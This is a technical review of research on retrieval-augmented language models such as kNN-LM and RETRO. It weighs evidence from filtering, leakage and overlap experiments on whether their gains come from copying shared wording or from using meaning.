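The gap in the first row is approximate because the two printed weights add up to slightly more than 1. In the first four cases, the neighbor with the most weight repeats at least one name from the query. The mushroom case is the best example of a match in meaning without shared wording, but the search barely favored the right neighbor. Five hand-picked cases can't establish a pattern, but they give little support to the idea that the highest weights come from meaning alone.

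### Whether the search does more than match n-grams

An n-gram model predicts the next word from counts of what followed the last few words in its training text. When Khandelwal and colleagues mixed one with their language model, validation perplexity fell by only about 0.2 points, compared with 1.9 when they used the datastore. They conclude that the learned vectors do more than match local context. The Warbrick case supports this conclusion, since a search for the longest matching ending would have ranked the passage about games higher.

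But an n-gram model is a weak form of surface matching. It matches backward from the last word and can't use anything beyond the first difference. In the Gallipoli example, it would match no more than "Turkey, to", even with no limit on length. In the Warbrick example, the name comes more than 60 words before the end of the query, but a score such as TF-IDF, computed over the whole passage, would count "Warbrick" and "Natives" as rare shared words and probably rank the same neighbor first. The comparison shows that the search uses more than the last few words, but not whether it uses more than shared words.

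The sizes of the two gains are also hard to interpret. Xu, Alon and Neubig mixed their language model with a second copy trained from a different random starting point. Perplexity fell from 21.75 to 18.94, a slightly larger drop than with a datastore, even though the copy retrieves nothing. The gain from mixing depends on how well the second predictor works and whether its mistakes differ from the first's. An n-gram model predicts much less accurately than a neural one, so it might add little even if wording explained most of the nearest-neighbor matches.

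The examples come from cases where retrieval helped a great deal, so we can't infer from them what the search returns for an ordinary token. Khandelwal and colleagues write that the most successful cases typically involve factual knowledge, names and near-duplicate sentences. Shared wording is a large part of the match in at least the last two. When Drozdov and colleagues later removed long shared sequences from a datastore, much but not all of the benefit disappeared.

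### Studies of many neighbors

In *Capturing Structural Locality in Non-parametric Language Models*, Xu, He and colleagues (2021) examined up to 1,024 neighbors for each test context in WikiText-103. They grouped the neighbors by whether they came from an article in the same category as the test context's article, such as "Pacific typhoon season", and by whether they came from a section with the same title.

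Closer neighbors were generally more likely to have the right next word, but at distances near zero, accuracy varied widely and didn't always improve as distance shrank. Among neighbors at the same distance, those from the same category of article as the query were usually more accurate. Hidden-state distance therefore doesn't capture some useful information about the subject.

The researchers then adjusted the distances according to category and section title, using seven fitted numbers. The ordinary datastore had lowered perplexity from 23.73 to 19.94, and the adjustment lowered it to 19.16. When both the category and the title match, the adjustment subtracts about 1.5 from the distance. For very close neighbors, this multiplies the weight by about four.

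Xu, He and colleagues drew one of their examples at random from the Wikipedia contexts that the adjustment helped. The query is about typhoon forecasts and ends with "the group raised their", and the next word is "forecast". One neighbor, also about typhoon forecasts, ends with "made their first" and has the same next word. Another describes a tsunami alert and ends with "who then upgraded their", and its next word is "warning". Before the adjustment, each neighbor had a weight of about 5%. The tsunami passage is closer to the query in phrasing and has a related subject, but it supports the wrong word. Xu, He and colleagues observe that the search is reasonably good at capturing "patterns and themed phrases", especially near the last token.

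The same study included Java source code, where the distances already reflected whether two files came from the same project. Code is more repetitive than encyclopedia text, and retrieval lowered perplexity by 29% on the Java code, compared with 16% on Wikipedia. The further adjustment for shared projects and folders lowered perplexity on the code by only 2.3%.

Finding closer neighbors doesn't necessarily improve predictions. Xu, Alon and Neubig replaced the usual approximate search with an exact one and computed the distances exactly in both cases. Perplexity rose slightly, from 19.67 to 19.74. They suspect that approximate search reduces overfitting, since their datastore contains the text the model was trained on.

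In *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025) used GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and made a new test set from WikiText-103 because the original test text shares so much vocabulary and phrasing with the training text. The 1,024 neighbors almost always included the target token when that token occurred at least 100,000 times in the datastore. For tokens that occurred fewer than ten times, a stored key's nearest neighbor usually had a different next token. Contexts that share a next word are therefore not always close together.

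Some of their examples suggest that a shared subject or similar grammar also brings contexts together. One query, from an article about a pop group, ends with "Perfume have performed the", and its three nearest neighbors are all followed by the correct next word, "song". Another query describes the operating system FreeBSD and ends with "Although for legal reasons", where the next word is "FreeBSD". Its nearest neighbors are followed by "the", "Perl" and "a". "Perl", the name of a programming language, fits the subject, while "the" and "a" fit only the grammar.

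*An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures* (Ghader and Monz, 2019) gives a fuller classification of the ten nearest neighbors of individual word occurrences in English-to-German translation systems. In a transformer, 67% of the neighbors were directly related to the original word in WordNet, a database that links words by meaning. In an older recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time, the figure was 24%. The recurrent network's neighbors had more similar grammatical structures, scoring 0.38 compared with the transformer's 0.31.

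These percentages don't apply to a kNN-LM, because a translation encoder represents a word it has already read and has no next word to predict. WordNet relations also include opposites, so the 67% doesn't measure agreement in meaning. No one seems to have published a comparable count for kNN-LM neighbors, so the proportions that match because of copied text, names, grammar or subject are unknown.

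## How much of the kNN-LM gain depends on long shared word sequences

In 2022, Drozdov and colleagues tried to measure how much of the average kNN-LM gain depends on repeated wording, which the printed examples can't show. They used Khandelwal and colleagues' trained model for WikiText-103 and their own model for PG-19. They first sorted predictions by how similar the nearest neighbor was, then deleted text from the datastore and measured the gain again.

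### Gains when the nearest neighbor is close

Drozdov and colleagues made one query for each of the 217,000 tokens in the WikiText-103 validation text. They ranked the queries by hidden-state distance to their nearest neighbor and split the ranking into 20 equal groups of about 10,850. They then compared each group's perplexity with and without retrieval. The relative gain from retrieval was largest in the groups with the closest neighbors.

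They then ranked the same queries by the TF-IDF distance between the query context and the neighbor's context. This changed how the queries were grouped, but not the search, the neighbors or the predictions. The pattern was much the same, with the largest gains where the two contexts shared the most words, weighted by TF-IDF.

A near-copy of the query is close by both measures, so the same queries may be in the top groups of both rankings. Drozdov and colleagues don't report how many are in both. In an earlier anonymous draft, they called the hidden-state measure "vector similarity", not "semantic similarity".

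### Deleting the long matches

To test the effect of wording more directly, Drozdov and colleagues looked for every sequence of eight or more tokens that occurs in both the stored text and the evaluation text. They left those sequences out of the datastore, along with the other tokens in a 200-token window centered on each one. The language model and the keys of the remaining contexts stayed the same.

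| Evaluation text | Perplexity without retrieval | With the full datastore | With the filtered datastore | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, test | 18.65 | 16.12 | 18.05 | 24% |
| WikiText-103, validation | 17.96 | 16.06 | 17.28 | 36% |
| PG-19, test | 50.95 | 43.93 | 44.97 | 85% |
| PG-19, validation | 60.83 | 52.49 | 53.34 | 90% |

The last column divides the gain with the filtered datastore by the gain with the full one. For the two test texts, that is

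$$\frac{18.65-18.05}{18.65-16.12}=\frac{0.60}{2.53}\approx 0.24 \qquad \frac{50.95-44.97}{50.95-43.93}=\frac{5.98}{7.02}\approx 0.85$$

About three quarters of the perplexity gain disappears on WikiText-103 and about 15% on PG-19. The shares are 78% and 16% when computed from the loss instead.

Retrieval lowered perplexity by about 14% on both test texts before the filtering, and by 3% on WikiText-103 and 12% on PG-19 afterwards. So two kNN-LMs with the same overall gain can depend on long matches to very different degrees.

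The share also varies within one collection. On the WikiText-103 validation text, 36% of the gain remains, 1.5 times the share on the test text. The test text has only 60 articles, so a few with near-copies in the training text could change its figure noticeably.

### Repetition in Wikipedia and in books

Drozdov and colleagues attribute the contrast to repetition. Citing earlier work, they note that WikiText-103 contains considerable duplicate text, and they expect more repetition in an encyclopedia than in a set of books. The filter would delete the stored Gallipoli passage, for example, because of its run of 37 shared words.

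Duplication is common in other collections too. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) report that one 61-word sentence occurs more than 60,000 times in C4, a large collection of web pages. They also found that more than 4% of the validation text in standard datasets overlaps with the training text. They removed repeated passages from the training text, whereas Drozdov and colleagues filtered only for overlap with the evaluation text and kept any passages that merely repeat one another within the datastore.

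The filter wouldn't necessarily delete every good match on WikiText-103. In the Warbrick example, the longest run shared by the two printed contexts is six words, "the first New Zealand team to". The filter would keep that neighbor unless a longer match with some evaluation text lay within about 100 tokens of it.

Drozdov and colleagues include a table of three PG-19 queries, with neighbors that remained after filtering. It shows the end of each context and the word that followed it.

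| Query | Nearest neighbor | A lower-ranked neighbor |
|---|---|---|
| "he said soothingly, laying his hand": *affectionately* | "said Mr. Ward earnestly, laying his hand": *on* | Rank 11, "said Peter, laying his hand": *affectionately* |
| "were thronged from pit to": *gallery* | "was crowded from pit to": *dome* | Rank 6, "swept alike from stall to": *gallery* |
| "I floated down its historic": *stream* | "a voyage up a picturesque and historic": *French* | Rank 42, "making their way up the majestic": *stream* |

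Drozdov and colleagues describe the top row as overlap in short n-grams, the middle row as shared local structure and the bottom row as shared meaning. The neighbor at rank 42 is a good example of shared meaning because it describes small boats on a river, as the query does, in almost entirely different words.

In all three rows, though, the nearest neighbor has the wrong next word, and a neighbor further down the list has the right one. The nearest neighbor also repeats at least as much of the query's ending as the other neighbor does. In the bottom row, the search ranked the passage with "historic" 41 places above the passage about boats. A kNN-LM with 1,024 neighbors can still use both passages, but Drozdov and colleagues don't give the weights, so we can't tell how much the passage about boats contributed. They also don't estimate how often each kind of match occurs.

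### Other effects of the filter

The WikiText-103 experiment can't show that three quarters of the gain comes from shared wording and one quarter from shared meaning, mainly because the filter deletes much more than the shared words.

Deleting an isolated match of eight tokens also deletes 192 other tokens, usually on the same subject and often with the same names. WikiText-103 articles average 3,600 tokens, so 18 evenly spaced matches would delete all of an average-length article. The match may also be trivial. If punctuation marks count as tokens, ", and at the end of the year" has eight tokens and can occur in an article on any subject.

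Drozdov and colleagues cite OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), as a precedent for the window. OpenAI looked for shared sequences of 13 words and removed a window of 200 characters, or about 35 English words, around each one. The kNN-LM filter acts on shorter matches and deletes several times as much text around each.

Deleting a long match also deletes correct answers, because for every word after the first in a run of 37 shared words, the stored context is paired with the exact token the corresponding query needs. Removing those contexts has to reduce the gain, whether the search found them through their wording, their names or their subject. The text that Khandelwal and colleagues retrieved about Anzac Day shares both its meaning and its words with the query, and the filter can't separate the two.

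The filter still leaves plenty of shared wording in place. Names, titles and phrases of up to seven tokens remain unless a longer match is nearby. Drozdov and colleagues suggest that short n-grams may account for some of the remaining gain on WikiText-103. The language model computed the remaining keys from the original, complete context, so they can also reflect deleted text. For example, a key may reflect a deleted sequence 150 tokens earlier.

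The experiment therefore tests how much the gain depends on near-duplicate passages together with the text around them. The evidence that they matter is fairly strong, because on WikiText-103 a kNN-LM loses most of its advantage when it can't retrieve text near a long match. But the paper doesn't report how much of each datastore the filter removed, and it has no control in which the researchers deleted the same amount of text on the same subjects regardless of wording.

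An experiment in *SILO Language Models* (2023) comes closer to that control. The researchers trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on out-of-copyright and permissively licensed text and put copyrighted books only in the datastore. They then measured perplexity on each of the seven Harry Potter novels using two datastores of about a billion tokens each, one that included the other six novels and one that included none of them.

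Averaged over the seven novels, perplexity was 17.4 without retrieval, 12.9 with the other six novels in the datastore and 16.5 without them. The share of the gain that remained was

$$\frac{17.4-16.5}{17.4-12.9}=\frac{0.9}{4.5}=0.20$$

Here, deleting books by series, without searching for matching phrases, removed 80% of the gain, close to the 76% that the filter removed on WikiText-103. This shows that most of the gain can depend on a small body of closely related text. However, unlike the WikiText-103 datastore, this one supplied new information, because the model had never trained on these books.

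This deletion has the reverse problem, because the novels also repeat one another's phrases. In one printed example, the query ends with "a jet of" and continues with "green light", as does its nearest neighbor, which comes from an earlier novel in the series. Removing the novels removes that phrase along with the characters and the plot. A cleaner experiment would reword the stored passages but keep their names and facts, as Zouak and colleagues did with search queries.

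Xu, Alon and Neubig obtained a little over half of the gain on WikiText-103 from an extra output layer, without retrieving any neighbors, which seems hard to reconcile with the filtering result. If that half didn't depend on stored text, deleting some of the text shouldn't remove three quarters of the gain. One possible explanation is that their output layer trained on the full text, including duplicates, and stored some of it in its parameters. The two papers also used different base models, so their shares of the gain needn't match.

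### Setting the mixing weight by similarity

If closer neighbors help more, the model should rely on them more. A standard kNN-LM uses the same mixing weight λ for every prediction, but Drozdov and colleagues varied it with the distance to the top neighbor. They sorted the validation queries by this distance, split them into equal groups and tried 19 values of λ from 0.05 to 0.95 in each group. At test time, the model uses the λ chosen for the range that contains the top neighbor's distance.

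More groups always fit the tuning text better, so the researchers chose the number of groups by tuning on one half of the validation text and checking perplexity on the other. There, perplexity stopped improving at about 16 to 32 groups. With 32 groups, test perplexity fell from 16.12 to 15.50.

The case of a single neighbor shows what the best λ depends on. With k = 1, the softmax gives that neighbor a weight of 1 at any distance, so the vote puts all its probability on one token. Suppose that in some group the token is correct a fraction a of the time, and that in those cases the model by itself gives it probability p. Apart from a constant, the average loss is

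$$L(\lambda) = -a\ln\bigl(\lambda+(1-\lambda)p\bigr)-(1-a)\ln(1-\lambda)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\lambda = \frac{a-p}{1-p}$$

when a is greater than p, and otherwise the best λ is 0. To take invented numbers, if the neighbor is right 90% of the time and the model gives those tokens a probability of 0.6, the best λ is 0.75. If the neighbor is right 30% of the time and the model gives 0.28, it is only 0.03. A single λ for both groups would be too low for one and too high for the other. A measure of similarity is useful here if it separates queries whose neighbors are usually right from those whose neighbors aren't, relative to what the model already predicts.

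Drozdov and colleagues compared hidden-state distance with TF-IDF distance for this purpose, varying the number of neighbors. The table gives perplexity on the WikiText-103 validation text, where the model without retrieval scores 17.96.

| Number of neighbors, k | Fixed λ | λ set by hidden-state distance | λ set by TF-IDF distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.10 | 16.63 | 16.38 |
| 8 | 16.66 | 16.19 | 16.06 |
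| 64 | 16.31 | 15.90 | 15.87 |
| 1,024 | 16.06 | 15.72 | 15.76 |

With 1,024 neighbors, the two measures are almost equal, scoring 15.50 and 15.54 on the test text. With fewer neighbors, TF-IDF does better. With only eight, it reaches 16.06, the same as the standard kNN-LM with 1,024.

This is good evidence that a count of shared words, weighted by rarity, can be used to judge when to rely on a retrieved neighbor. It is much weaker evidence about how the search works, because every result in the table used hidden states to find the neighbors and TF-IDF only to set how much weight they got. A search by TF-IDF might have returned different neighbors and done worse. The nearly equal results also don't show that hidden-state distance measures only wording, because two different measures can pick out the same queries as having near-copies in the datastore.

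Drozdov and colleagues suggest that TF-IDF does better with few neighbors because lexical similarity is more precise. Another possible reason is that TF-IDF adds new information, since the search has already used hidden-state distance to pick the neighbor. With 1,024 neighbors, agreement among them about the next word also provides a check. The advantage at k = 1 is 0.25 points, but the paper reports it only for the validation text, which the researchers also used to tune λ.

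With the full WikiText-103 datastore, setting λ by hidden-state distance improved test perplexity by 0.62. With long matches deleted, it improved perplexity by only 0.02, from 18.05 to 18.03. Most of the benefit of knowing the distance therefore seems to have come from recognizing passages in or around long matches. On PG-19, the improvement was 0.35 with the full datastore and 0.19 with long matches deleted. In books, hidden-state distance must therefore carry some useful information besides the presence of a long match, which could be shorter shared phrases, grammar or meaning.

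Later systems also vary λ from one prediction to the next. *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution* (2024) computes λ from the ratio of the neighbors' smallest and largest retrieval scores, which it uses to estimate how uncertain their prediction is. This method does not need a separate measure of shared words.

### Later tests on larger models

The closest later test uses a model that reads retrieved passages. In *Scaling Retrieval-Based Language Models with a Trillion-Token Datastore*, Shao, He and colleagues (2024) built a datastore of 1.4 trillion tokens, mostly web pages, for Meta's seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model. A separate embedding model retrieves 256-word documents, and the system places the best three before the text Llama-2 is to continue.

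Shao and colleagues compared three levels of filtering, the lowest of which removed nothing. Their standard filter removed a document if it shared 32 consecutive words with the text to be predicted, or if the two texts shared at least 80% of their 13-word sequences. The strictest filter removed any document that shared eight consecutive words with the text to be predicted, which was roughly 500 words long. After each filter, the next-best documents replaced those removed.

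Perplexity got worse as the filter became stricter. Shao and colleagues conclude that the benefit to language modeling comes mainly from lexical overlap. Retrieval still helped under the strictest filter, which they take as a sign that documents with related meaning but little shared wording can improve predictions. They present the comparison as a graph and don't calculate what share of the gain remains after filtering.

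This result points the same way as the one on WikiText-103, with a model about 28 times as large and a datastore more than 10,000 times as large. It also has some of the same weaknesses. The filter drops a whole document for one eight-word match, so it removes the document's subject matter and names along with the shared wording, but it leaves shorter shared phrases in place. Llama-2 can also use a document in ways that a kNN-LM can't, for example by copying a name from the middle of it.

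The same filters made little difference to Llama-2's answers on Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. Shao and colleagues think this is because the datastore contains fewer copies of that test. Long matches may therefore affect perplexity a lot without having as large an effect on question answering, where a name or a date from the retrieved document is often enough.

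No one appears to have repeated the eight-token test on a kNN-LM with a deduplicated datastore or a newer language model. The 24% and 85% figures still come from a single paper and a 2019 model design.

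## How models that read retrieved passages copy from them

A kNN-LM gets one token from each neighbor, while RETRO reads 128 tokens from each and can copy a word or phrase from anywhere among them. Borgeaud and colleagues concluded that RETRO copies retrieved text but also generalizes from it, but Norlund and colleagues, who later rebuilt the model, concluded that its gains come "almost exclusively" from copying tokens verbatim.

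### Copies of the test text

RETRO's full datastore, MassiveText, holds about 1.8 trillion tokens of web pages, books, news, code and Wikipedia articles. A collection that large probably contains parts of any public test, so Borgeaud and colleagues deleted the WikiText-103 validation and test articles from their copy of Wikipedia and removed every training document that was too similar to a test document. They measured similarity by dividing the number of 13-token sequences that two documents share by the number of different sequences in the two together, and they set the limit at 0.8.

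This filter finds whole copies but misses partial ones. If a 1,000-token web page copies half of a 1,000-token test article, their similarity is only about 0.33. RETRO can then copy from the pages that the filter misses. For example, the first 64 tokens of the WikiText-103 article on the actor Daniel Radcliffe retrieve web pages with the same biography, and these pages continue with almost the same words as the article's second chunk. The second chunk then retrieves the text of the third.

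To see how much the stored text matters, the researchers trained a model on WikiText-103, taught it to use passages from Wikipedia, and then changed only the text it searched.

| Text searched | Tokens, in billions | Test perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22.96 |
| Wikipedia | 4 | 18.97 |
| 1% of MassiveText | 18 | 20.33 |
| C4 (web pages) | 174 | 10.23 |
| 10% of MassiveText | 179 | 14.95 |
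| All of MassiveText | 1,792 | 3.92 |

A perplexity of 18.97 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5% for the correct token, and 3.92 to about 26%. Borgeaud and colleagues attribute the last result partly to copies that their filter missed. C4 works much better than a sample of MassiveText with slightly more tokens, and Wikipedia works better than a mixed sample more than four times as large, so size isn't the only factor.

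Leaked text can also outweigh a large difference in model size. Among models trained on MassiveText, the largest without retrieval had seven billion parameters and a perplexity of 10.65 on the WikiText-103 validation text, while a RETRO model with 172 million parameters reached 3.32.

### The gain on text without long matches

Borgeaud and colleagues then measured how much retrieval helps on text that the datastore doesn't contain. They used r(C), the longest run of tokens that a chunk shares with nearby stored passages, divided by the chunk's length. For each limit α, they scored only the chunks with r(C) no higher than α:

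$$\text{bpb}(\alpha) = \frac{\sum_{C:\,r(C)\le\alpha}\ell(C)}{\sum_{C:\,r(C)\le\alpha}N(C)}$$

Here ℓ(C) is the loss on a chunk in bits and N(C) is the chunk's length in bytes. The result is in bits per byte, where lower is better, and it lets researchers compare models that tokenize text differently. When α is 1, the score covers the whole test text. When α is 12.5%, the lowest limit, the score covers only chunks whose longest shared run is at most 8 of 64 tokens.

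On C4 and WikiText-103, raising the limit improved the scores of all the models, and RETRO's scores improved fastest because it can copy the leaked chunks directly. But RETRO also did better than the ordinary models with the limit at 12.5%. The researchers plot this remaining gain but don't give a number for it. They take it as a sign that RETRO can generalize from its parameters and its datastore together, and conclude that leakage explains only a modest fraction of its gains.

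Two other test sets show roughly how large the gain is when there is little to leak. One is a set of 23 Wikipedia articles that editors wrote or heavily revised in September 2021, after the researchers collected their datastore. The other, Curation Corpus, contains summaries of news articles. The table gives bits per byte for the largest models, which have about seven billion parameters.

| Test text | Overlap with stored text | Without retrieval | With retrieval | Reduction |
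|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Some | 0.78 | 0.66 | 15% |
| Wikipedia, September 2021 | Almost none | 0.65 | 0.61 | 6% |
| Curation Corpus | Almost none | 0.52 | 0.50 | 4% |

We can't subtract one row from another to find the effect of leakage, because the texts differ in other ways. A news summary, for example, contains only information from an article the model has just read, so retrieval can add little. The 2021 articles are better evidence, because retrieval improved RETRO's predictions of them even though the datastore had almost no copies of them.

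Even when the retrieved text doesn't come from a copy of the test document, a model can still gain by copying words from it. One of the 2021 articles is about the novel *Great Circle*, and its third chunk describes the novel's reception, including its rating on the review site Book Marks and its place on the *New York Times* best-seller list. The nearest stored passage describes the reception of a different novel in much the same terms, then quotes *Publishers Weekly*. The next chunk of the test article also names *Publishers Weekly*, and retrieval greatly reduced the loss on the tokens in that name.

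Borgeaud and colleagues present this as RETRO extracting a specific fact from a passage that isn't a duplicate. It is also copying, because the magazine's name appears in the passage. The eight-token limit doesn't exclude such cases, because most names, dates and titles are shorter than that. The gain at 12.5% therefore shows that RETRO doesn't depend on copying long runs of text, but it doesn't show whether RETRO does anything besides copying short ones.

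Copying can work even when meaning offers no help. Borgeaud and colleagues gave RETRO the first 100 decimals of π. With retrieval, it found pages with more digits and continued the sequence correctly, but without retrieval it went wrong after two digits. In the *Great Circle* case, by contrast, the retrieved passage was useful because it described the same kind of event, and the shared phrases were a sign of that.

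### What RETRO uses in a passage

Borgeaud and colleagues also trained smaller models, with 247 million parameters, that could read only half of each retrieved passage, either the chunk that matched the query or its continuation.

| Text that the model reads | Bits per byte on C4 | Share of the full gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.987 | – |
| The matching chunk | 0.950 | 22% |
| Its continuation | 0.895 | 56% |
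| Both | 0.822 | 100% |

The continuation helps more than twice as much as the matching chunk, although the search never compares it with the query. One would expect this from a model that looks up how a similar text continued.

The two halves together also help more than the sum of their separate gains, which is 78%. This is probably because RETRO can use the matching chunk to line up the passage with its own text and find where to copy from. RETRO's design makes this easier by encoding the distance between each position in its text and each position in the passage, assuming that the query and the matching chunk start at the same point.

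The search tends to find passages on related subjects. When Borgeaud and colleagues restricted it to Wikipedia, the neighbors usually came from articles two or three links away from the article RETRO was predicting, compared with more than five links between random articles. So a copied word often comes from a passage on a related subject, and a count of copied words alone can't show whether the subject mattered.

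### Sorting single tokens by overlap

Norlund and colleagues suspected that even when overlap is low, the gain is in predicting the copied tokens themselves. They trained a version of RETRO with 425 million parameters and gave it a datastore of 52 billion tokens, about 2.5% the size of the original datastore. The model read two neighbors for each chunk, neither from the chunk's own document.

Retrieval lowered the average loss by 11%, with reductions of 42% on code from GitHub and 3% on Wikipedia. Borgeaud and colleagues had similarly found that retrieval reduced their largest model's bits per byte on code by 53%. Programmers reuse one another's files, so a search through code finds many near-copies.

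Norlund and colleagues then sorted the validation tokens by leftward overlap, the length of the longest run of tokens that ends at the target token and also occurs in a neighbor. With retrieval on, the loss on tokens with an overlap of 5 was 6% of the loss on tokens with an overlap of 0. They suggest that RETRO enters a "copy mode" when the preceding tokens match a neighbor.

The 6% figure overstates the effect of retrieval because it compares different tokens. Any language model can easily predict the last word of "at the end of the", with or without a neighbor that contains the phrase. The tokens with no overlap also include the first chunk of every text, for which RETRO has no neighbors and little earlier text to predict from. The sequences were at most 1,024 tokens long, so the first chunk makes up at least one sixteenth of each.

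A second comparison avoids this problem by scoring the same token twice, with retrieval off and on:

$$\Delta L_i = L_i^{\text{off}} - L_i^{\text{on}}$$

A positive difference means that retrieval helped. At an overlap of 0, retrieval helped on some tokens and hurt on others, and the total was slightly negative. The total was positive at every higher overlap, and retrieval almost never hurt at overlaps of 3 or more. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from tokens that also occur in a neighbor, including many with an overlap well below 8.

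Some of those tokens belong to duplicated documents. An overlap of 65 or more means that the neighbor contains the whole query chunk and continues with the same words as the test text. Both the number of tokens and the total gain rise suddenly at that point, so such duplicates must be common in this collection. The gain from them is leakage of the kind that Borgeaud and colleagues tried to filter out, and it is weak evidence of how RETRO uses an ordinary neighbor.

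### Limits of the evidence for copying

On average, RETRO gained nothing from passages that lacked the next word, even though a passage about a book's "reviewers", for example, could make the word "critics" more likely without containing it.

However, an average near zero doesn't rule out some help from meaning. RETRO doesn't mix two distributions by a fixed formula, as a kNN-LM does, but its probabilities also have to add up to 1. Suppose that it moves 10% of its probability to words that occur in its neighbors. Every other word keeps 0.9 times its former probability, which adds 0.105 to the loss whenever one of those words comes next. Any help from meaning would have to offset this increase before it showed up as a gain.

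At higher overlaps, the sorting doesn't show how RETRO arrived at the word. In the "Publishers Weekly" example, RETRO may have matched the phrase about Book Marks and copied what came later, or it may have represented both texts as accounts of a novel's reception and picked out the name of a reviewer. Either way, the prediction is the same and both words count as overlapping tokens. The claim that the gains come almost exclusively from copying is true if copying means any use of a word in the passage, but that doesn't imply that RETRO ignores what the passage means.

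Doostmohammadi and colleagues found that RETRO's gain on a chunk is more closely related to the number of tokens the chunk shares with the retrieved passage than to embedding distance. This finding has the same problem, because they too compared the passage with the chunk that RETRO was predicting.

Sorting tokens by an overlap that includes the target token also separates successful copying from failed copying. Suppose a neighbor repeats the last four tokens of the text, and RETRO gives high probability to the token that comes next in the neighbor. If the text continues with that token, the overlap is at least 5, and the gain is counted there. If the text continues differently, the overlap is probably 0 or 1, and the loss is counted in that group. Any model that copies would therefore show few losses at high overlap.

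At low overlap, chance plays a large part. If a word makes up a fraction f of all tokens, the probability that it occurs somewhere in two random passages of 128 tokens is about

$$1-(1-f)^{256}$$

| Frequency of the word | Chance that it occurs in the two passages |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 92% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 23% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03% |

If retrieval improves the prediction of "of", the reason may be the passage's grammar or subject rather than the presence of "of" in it. A shared rare name is much stronger evidence of copying. Norlund and colleagues' totals combine common words like "of" with rare names.

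Rubin and Berant (2023), in *Retrieval-Pretrained Transformer*, provide direct evidence that overlap with the target is a poor guide to how a search works. Their model, RPT, reads passages much as RETRO does but retrieves them from earlier in the same document. They trained its search to rank passages higher when they raise the probability that a separate language model assigns to the next chunk. For comparison, they trained a second version to rank passages higher when they share words with the query and the next chunk, and built a RETRO-like model that searches with BM25.

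BM25 found the passages that shared the most words with the query, but those passages didn't share more words with the next chunk. The search trained on probability found passages that shared more words with the next chunk than those found by the search trained on word overlap. The model using it also made better predictions, with a perplexity of 10.96 on PG-19, compared with 11.59 using the search trained on word overlap and 11.44 using BM25.

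High overlap with the target can therefore come from a search for useful passages, whatever makes them useful. The test doesn't cleanly separate wording from meaning, because Rubin and Berant used BM25 to preselect the 20 candidates that the language model scored during training. Even so, someone who counted the words shared with the next chunk would have mistaken their less lexical search for the more lexical one.

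### Passages with the same meaning in other words

Norlund and colleagues proposed a better test, in which a model is trained with passages that mean the same as the text but use different words. Samuel, Charpentier and Wold (2024) did something close to this in *More Room for Language*. They had a language model paraphrase 400 million words of Wikipedia and told it to make each passage look as different as possible without changing its meaning. They then trained small models, with up to 98 million parameters, to fill in missing words in the original while reading the paraphrase.

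The originals and paraphrases had an average cosine similarity of 0.88. Their average BLEU score, which measures shared sequences of one to four words, was 13%, and it fell to 7% when the researchers left out names and digits. So the passages shared most of their meaning but little of their wording, and names and digits made up a good part of the wording they shared.

Samuel and colleagues removed the paraphrases and tested the models' recall of facts, using statements drawn from Wikipedia. A model that always ranked the right word first would score 100. The largest model scored 41.5 when trained with paraphrases, 49.1 when random passages had replaced half of them during training, and 53.6 when trained without any. The model stored fewer facts when the paraphrases were more reliable, which suggests that it had learned to look the facts up in reworded text.

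A model can therefore learn to use a passage that repeats few of the text's phrases. But the paraphrase often contained the missing word, particularly if it was a name, so the model could still copy it once it had found the right place. The experiment therefore gives more evidence about how a model finds a word than about whether it copies one.

It also raises a doubt about Norlund and colleagues' comparison. They couldn't train a separate model without retrieval, so they switched retrieval off in their model. If that model had come to rely on its neighbors for facts, it would do worse without them than an ordinary model, and the gain from retrieval would look too large. Borgeaud and colleagues trained both kinds of model and found little difference. On C4, RETRO with retrieval off matched the ordinary models to two decimals at all four sizes. On WikiText-103, the smallest models had perplexities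 of 25.88 and 25.62. The overall result probably holds, though RETRO with retrieval off could still be worse at particular facts.

Research on other language models suggests that they can copy in more than one way. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) examines attention heads, the components that pass information from one position in a text to another. Disabling the heads that copy single tokens made models worse at repeating a list word for word. Disabling a different set, which appear to copy the representation of a whole word or concept, made models worse at tasks that depend on what the listed words mean. No comparable experiment on RETRO seems to exist, so we don't know whether its cross-attention copies in both ways.

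In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) changed the internal states of language models while the models answered questions using a passage. They found it easier to make a model copy a word from the passage than to make it answer from its parameters. Intervening at various places in the input could cause copying, but getting the model to answer from its parameters depended much more on intervening at the right tokens.

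### How a model learns to copy

RETRO's cross-attention parameters start out random, so the model does not initially copy from retrieved passages. Training adjusts these parameters only if the passages help predict the text. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann (2025), in *Studying the Role of Input-Neighbor Overlap in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Training Efficiency*, tested how closely the passages must resemble the text for this to happen.

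They added retrieval to a 345-million-parameter language model and continued its training on the Pile, a large public collection of text. They trained ten versions, each with a different cap on the number of tokens that a neighbor could share with the query chunk. For each chunk, they fetched 20 neighbors, discarded those above the cap and gave the model the two remaining neighbors with the most overlap. If fewer than two remained, they filled the gap with zeros. During testing, no version had a cap.

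In this design, the researchers avoided one problem with the earlier studies by counting the tokens that a neighbor shares with the query, not with the chunk the model has to predict. They also controlled this overlap instead of sorting predictions by it afterward.

After 4,000 training steps, perplexity was about the same for all versions with caps up to 32 of the 64 tokens. Above that, it fell sharply as the cap rose. With more training, the versions with higher caps all reached a perplexity of about 5.6, although the one with a cap of 38 took noticeably longer. The versions with lower caps stayed at about 10. Doostmohammadi and Kuhlmann call the models with low perplexity "activated", meaning they have learned to use retrieval.

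In the test, the models with low caps read the same kinds of neighbors as the others, including near-copies, but made little use of them. Evidently, a model copies from its neighbors only if its training included enough passages from which copying worked.

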